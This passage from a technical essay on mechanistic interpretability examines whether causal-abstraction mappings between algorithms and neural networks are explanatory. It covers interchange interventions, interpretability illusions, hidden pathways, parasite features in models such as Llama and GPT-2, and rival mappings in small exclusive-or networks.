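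Another option is to ask what the states represent. Philosophers such as Oron Shagrir, Mark Sprevak and Michael Rescorla have argued that meaning can help determine which computation a system performs. A cell would then count as storing the first object only if there were independent grounds for saying that it represents that object. This is reasonable for inputs and outputs, because the task gives them their meaning. But B₁ lies between them, and the main reason to say that it represents sameness is its causal role, which the mapping was supposed to establish. Unless B₁ gets its meaning from some other source, the argument is circular.

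Both responses also require giving up a purely interventionist view of explanation. Geiger and colleagues point out that a contrived translation is acceptable on that view, because we can use it to bring about every result the algorithm predicts and to change one variable without disturbing the others. They suggest reading the theorem as a recipe for controlling a network. In the two-unit layer, though, this recipe is poor. To get "no" we set Z₁ to −1, which we could have done without mentioning V, and we had to run the algorithm ourselves to know that "no" was the answer we wanted.

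### A thin notion of implementation

Geiger and colleagues prefer to keep the definition of implementation and accept that it is weak. With unrestricted translations, a network may well implement every algorithm for its task, just as the odd circuit M* implements the equality circuit, but most of these facts explain nothing. An explanation requires more than implementation, and above all it has to predict what the network will do on untested inputs.

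They give three reasons for this standard. Researchers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour, and they often want to know how it will behave after more training. Also, a task such as summarising a text has no complete list of inputs, so a mapping that fits only a benchmark's examples doesn't explain how the system does the task.

Our table does badly by this standard because it has no entry for a new kind of object given to the two-unit network. The equality circuit does make a prediction in that case, as in the example of the child who moves on from faces to arrows.

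The standard has a weakness when a task has only 16 possible inputs, because no new inputs are left to predict. Geiger and colleagues seem willing to accept the consequence, and find it hard to see what more anyone could demand for a single, precisely defined behaviour of a single system. But we can also demand predictions of the results of new swaps. A table built from 200 of the 240 pairs can't predict the other 40, whereas a rule such as "copy H₁ and H₂" covers all of them.

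Testing on held-out swaps would expose a lookup table, but not the maps that Sutter and colleagues learned for untrained networks. Those maps did well on new examples of the same kind but failed when the examples contained new names. The test's result therefore depends heavily on how much the test inputs differ from those used to find the map, and the theory doesn't specify how much difference is enough.

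If "this network implements the equality circuit" is true of nearly every network that solves the task, an engineer learns nothing from the claim. Researchers who adopt the thin notion of implementation therefore have to report the class of maps and the range of new inputs with the claim.

### Predicting when a language model will be wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether mappings have this predictive value. They took algorithms that earlier work had matched to language models and checked whether the matching cells could predict which of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers would be right. The five tasks included completing sentences about giving, judging whether a price lies within a range, and answering multiple-choice exam questions.

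The researchers used linear maps and ordinary prompts to find the cells. They then changed the prompts without changing the task, for instance by using names from another language or a different currency, and this made the model less accurate. On the sentences about giving, foreign names lowered its accuracy from 98% to 83%.

Their best method, counterfactual simulation, is an interchange test on one new prompt at a time. Suppose the right answer to the new prompt is the person named first. The researchers copy the cell for "first or second" from the new prompt into runs on several prompts the model is known to answer correctly. If the cell has the right value, each of these runs should now give the first name in its own prompt. The more often this happens, the more likely the model's answer to the new prompt is to be right.

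They compared this with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Task and change | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence, best version | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
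| Giving: names from another language | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Prices: different currency | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Exam questions: distracting text added | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| Following instructions: prompt rephrased | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered settings, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. It had no such lead on unaltered prompts, where the probe scored 0.955 on the price task, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation, and the model's confidence was slightly better than either on exam questions. The probe had evidently picked up signs of a correct answer that disappeared when the currency changed.

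Part of swapping's advantage comes from choosing the right location. When the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the cells, its score on foreign names rose from 0.607 to 0.806, still well below the 0.997 they got by swapping.

This is good evidence that a mapping can give information about a model beyond the examples used to find it, unlike the theorem's translations. Huang and colleagues tried only linear maps, so the results don't show that linear maps are the right ones. The method also needs an algorithm to start from. Its lead in the table is smallest for exam questions and following instructions, where researchers know only part of the model's mechanism. For exam questions, the algorithm covered little more than the multiple-choice format.

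Cells with higher IIA were generally better predictors of whether the model answered correctly, but this relation broke down as IIA approached 100%. Some cells in early layers had near-perfect IIA but predicted poorly, probably because the model computes those variables correctly whether or not its final answer is right. Huang and colleagues suggest that when two cells have similar IIA, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts the model's mistakes.

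## Spurious and rival mappings

Allowing only linear maps rules out lookup tables like the one in the previous section. But a successful swap may still work through a connection the network doesn't normally use, because a linear map can take information from one direction and write it into an unrelated one. A network may also match several algorithms perfectly, or match one algorithm in several places.

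### A disconnected direction and a dormant one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a small network that copies its input, x, to its output. It has three hidden units:

- U₁ = x, but its weight to the output is 0, so it is disconnected.
- U₂ = 0 on every input, but its weight to the output is 2, so it is dormant.
- U₃ = x, and its weight to the output is 1.

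The network computes its output through U₃ alone. The table shows what happens when we run the network on x = 1 and swap in values from a run on x = 5.

| What we swap | Hidden units after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| U₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| U₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| U₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| the direction halfway between U₁ and U₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Swapping along the halfway direction works as well as swapping U₃, although neither of the direction's two units affects the output in an ordinary run. U₁ differs between the inputs, and the swap turns part of that difference into a change in U₂, which affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

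Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. When a sentence first mentions Mary and John and then ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction for the signal in layer 8's block of neurons, which the earlier research had found to contribute very little, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output.

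They then swapped values between prompts that mention the names in opposite orders. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100%, the model on average has no preference between the names, and above 100% it prefers the wrong one.

| What they swapped | Block of neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| all the activations | −8% | 124% |
| the learned direction | 47% | 141% |
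| the learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

In the block of neurons, the learned direction had a large effect, but the whole block did not have the intended effect. Removing the direction's disconnected part also eliminated most of its effect. Such parts are easy to find because the block reduces 3,072 activations to 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the activation dimensions have no effect on the outputs.

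### Whether this is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that a direction can be faithful even if part of it is disconnected. Some of the changes that inputs cause in a network's activations have no effect on later layers, and a faithful direction may include a few of these changes.

They support this by applying the test to U₃, the unit that everyone agrees is causally responsible for the effect. Without its disconnected part, U₃ becomes the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the original effect, so the test would reject U₃.

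This calculation is invalid because the shortened direction has a length of only 0.45, which weakens the swap. When we rescale it to length 1, as the formula for swapping along a direction requires, the output is 5 again. (Wu and colleagues note that the original code does rescale, but say this makes the loss larger.) The halfway direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because a network with one output has only one direction that affects that output. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues admit in a footnote that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer can exchange the halfway direction and U₃.

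The reply is stronger on GPT-2. Swapping along the direction in the block of neurons changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, although the model gets about 92% of these prompts right. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failed search. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure how far the swap shifts the model's preference between answers, because several components often contribute to one signal, and three shifts of this size together would change the answer.

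Both groups found the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8, where swaps along their learned directions changed the answer 70% to 75% of the time. Atticus Geiger co-authored both the reply and the published version of Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). The reply's general point seems right, since a disconnected part alone doesn't make a mapping spurious. It is more suspicious that a learned direction had an effect that the whole block lacked.

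Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general check. Swapping a whole state involves no learning, so its effect comes from the network alone. If we divide the state into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up to roughly the effect of swapping the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if swapping the rest moves the answer in the opposite direction.

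In a small Qwen model that judged movie reviews, a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Training had selected the direction that made the desired answer as likely as possible. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. A larger learned effect is therefore not stronger evidence that the network uses the direction.

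### Hidden pathways

A swap can also put a network into a state that no ordinary input produces, as swapping K₃ did. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* found that three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search, produce such states. The paper also shows how these states can mislead, using a small network with three ReLU units that answers "A" if any unit is active and "B" otherwise. Each class has two kinds of input. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the average difference between the two classes to the activations that feed the units.

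| Input | Units | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| A, second kind | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| B, either kind | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| B, first kind, after the change | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| B, second kind, after the change | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |

Both changes give the desired answer, but the first does so through the third unit, which no ordinary input activates. The paper calls this a hidden pathway. Such a pathway may also have effects that appear only in certain contexts. In an extended version of the network, a context signal normally has to exceed 1 to produce a third answer, "C", but after the change 0.75 is enough.

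The experiment supports the claim that adding the difference produces "A". It gives weaker support to the claim that the network normally recognises A in this way, because half of the evidence comes from a unit that plays no part in recognising A.

One remedy is to move the altered state to the nearest mixture of ordinary A states. This closes the hidden pathway but also cancels the other change, which worked through a unit that A inputs use. The paper favors adding a penalty to the search when a swapped state is far from the average ordinary state with the same variable values. In a task with ten classes, searching with this penalty alone reduced the distance between swapped and ordinary states from 0.032 to 0.007, while the IIA stayed above 99%. Mappings with smaller distances also tended to work better on classes not used in the search. The paper warns that a small distance makes hidden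 pathways less likely but doesn't exclude them.

### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues describe a kind of spurious mapping, which they call a parasite feature, that may leave the network in an ordinary state. It joins a discriminative direction, which separates inputs by some property, to an unrelated steering direction, which changes the answer. The discriminative direction may affect other tasks, unlike U₁, and the steering direction may be active in ordinary runs, unlike U₂.

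We can put numbers on their thought experiment about the inert gender neuron. Suppose the neuron is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and the direction that controls the verb is at −0.5 for singular subjects and +0.5 for plural ones. In a sentence about a man, we replace the value along the direction halfway between the neuron's axis and the verb direction with the value from a sentence about a woman. This adds 1 to both coordinates. The verb coordinate rises from −0.5 to +0.5, and the model answers "are". The gender neuron still affects nothing. The verb changes because the map converts the difference in gender into a shift along the verb direction.

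Sutter and colleagues prove that a reversible linear map can always do this under three assumptions:

- Steerability: pushing the network's state far enough along some direction produces one answer, and pushing it far enough the other way produces the other answer.
- Discrimination: along some direction, inputs with the property and inputs without it lie on opposite sides of a gap.
- Sufficient separation: inputs in the same group lie close enough together that the map can stretch the gap into a push that changes the answer, without the differences inside a group doing the same. The two directions must also not be parallel.

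For example, suppose one group lies between 0.95 and 1.05 on the discriminative direction and the other between −1.05 and −0.95. On the steering direction, all inputs lie between −0.2 and 0.2, and the answer changes above 1 and below −1. A swap between groups must move the state by more than 1.2 to guarantee that the answer changes, and a swap within a group must move it by less than 0.8 to guarantee that the answer stays the same. The groups are at least 1.9 apart and each is at most 0.1 wide, so the map can meet both conditions by multiplying differences by any number between about 0.63 and 8.

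The assumptions don't require the network to connect the property with the answer. But the proof also requires the network to give the algorithm's answers when nobody intervenes. A swap within a group doesn't change the answer, so the swap fails if that answer was wrong.

A second theorem covers rotations. Its assumptions are stricter because a rotation can't stretch differences, so the gap between the groups must be large before the rotation.

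### Gender and the carried one

To find parasite features in trained models, Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole state and then applies a reversible linear map to the first two coordinates. The researchers then swapped the first coordinate of the result.

They first tried an algorithm that no competent speaker of English follows. It predicts a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one, so "The woman next to the counter" should continue with "are". In many layers of Pythia-1b, they found maps that let interventions on the subject's gender control the verb, and these maps worked better than rotations. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best map multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did as well as the other maps,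 at about 12, so allowing only rotations may not exclude parasites.

This mapping is not an exact abstraction, because the model outputs "is" after "the woman" without intervention. The researchers trained the map so that swaps between subjects of the same gender change nothing. If we also require the model to match the algorithm in these cases, it fails.

The second experiment is more worrying because its hypothesis is reasonable. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and Mueller and colleagues propose in their benchmark that it computes the carried 1 as a separate variable. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry, and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If they are right, replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations failed to find such a variable, but the more flexible maps succeeded, most clearly at layer 20.

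To see how the mappings worked, the researchers examined the two coordinates that the linear map produces. They moved the states of randomly chosen prompts to points across the plane these coordinates define and recorded how the answer changed at each point. They did the same for gender at layer 4 of Pythia-1b, and for a real feature, whether a subject is singular or plural.

| | Where ordinary prompts lie | Which movements change the answer |
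|---|---|---|
| Real feature (subject number) | each group in the region that produces its own answer | movements from one group towards the other |
| Gender and carry mappings | both groups in a region where the answer stays the same | movements at right angles to the line between the groups |

In the plane for the carry, prompts with a carry were clearly separate from prompts without one, but moving a state straight from one group to the other changed nothing. The answer rose or fell by 10 only when the state moved sideways.

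Another test supports this diagnosis. The researchers searched for maps under which the same difference between prompts would raise or lower the sum by a number from 1 to 9, instead of by 10. Every search found a map with at least 96.6% accuracy. Carrying a 1 should not change a sum by 3, so the map's success with 10 is poor evidence that the model carries in this way.

### Removing the carry subspace

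If Llama used these two dimensions to carry digits, removing them should cause errors in its addition. Sutter and colleagues removed them at layer 20 and let the run continue.

| What they removed | Accuracy on two-digit sums |
|---|---|
| nothing | 99.1% |
| the two dimensions found by the map | 98.8% |
| two random dimensions, ten trials | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

The loss is slightly larger than for random dimensions, so the subspace may matter a little. But if the last digits are random, 45% of sums need a carry, and a model that could no longer carry would get nearly all of them wrong.

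This is essentially the inhibition experiment of matched interlevel experiments (MIE), and it reveals a problem that interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) did not detect. A swap shows that writing a certain value into the subspace can change the answer, but not that the answer normally depends on what is there. The subspace would also satisfy Craver's 2007 criterion, because it varies with the input and some changes to it change the answer. MIE requires separate excitation and inhibition experiments, and the carry subspace passes only the excitation experiment.

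Sutter and colleagues add that other parts of a language model can compensate for a missing component, so a small loss after ablation is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use the subspace. K₃ in the equality network and the backup copies in the majority-vote network also fail inhibition tests, even though the networks use them. In Llama, the geometry and the success with other numbers also count against this mapping, which makes the case much stronger than the ablation alone would. The model may still represent the carry somewhere, perhaps in a non-linear form.

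### How many mappings fit one network

A mapping that isn't spurious can still have rivals. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counts them in networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can compute this function. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and another checks whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is.

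In the first of two approaches to the network, the researchers chose two algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's variables with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. They found 159 such mappings from variables to neurons, excluding redundant variants, with some for each algorithm.

In the second, they looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still compute "exclusive or" when the rest of the network is removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

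Larger networks had more rival explanations. When the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The last few layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, contained 3,209 circuits.

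These numbers partly reflect how simple the task is. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so apart from added noise, just 16 pairs of base and source inputs test each variable. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer rivals, at least up to four gates. The circuits also show what parts of the network can do alone, which may differ from what they do together.

### Whether plurality is a defect

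Under the paper's definition, two explanations are incompatible if they give different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This definition is too strict. In the majority-vote network, any two of the three copies form a perfect cell for B₁, so the three possible pairs count as three incompatible explanations, even though all three follow from the fact that two copies are enough to decide the vote.

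Two exact mappings cannot contradict each other about an intervention that both cover, because the network gives only one result and both predict it. The paper mentions a pragmatic view on which several explanations are acceptable as long as each helps people predict and control the network. It compares this to classical mechanics, whose two standard formulations start from different quantities but make the same predictions.

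Rival mappings become a problem when a researcher claims more than the interventions support. One map makes the carry change Llama's answers by 10, and another makes it change them by 3. Both can be good ways to change the answers, but at most one can describe how the model adds. An engineer who deleted the subspace to stop the model from carrying would find that it still carries. A claim that a variable has only one location can also be wrong, and someone who monitored or edited one cell might overlook another with the same function.

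Wu and colleagues suggest eliminating some rivals by mapping more of the network's parts, since two descriptions that agree about one hidden unit may disagree about another. They still expect complex networks to have several fully correct abstractions, especially when the algorithms are simple. In the exhaustive searches, neither simplicity nor sparsity narrowed the candidates to one, and it would be odd to reject an entirely different account because it uses one more neuron.

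*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also proposes that researchers give a causal reason for leaving a component out of an explanation. This would help with the carry, because whatever Llama really uses to carry lies outside the subspace, and a search for it would show that the mapping had missed it. But the requirement needs an exception for intermediate steps, such as the second hidden layer that the equality circuit leaves out.
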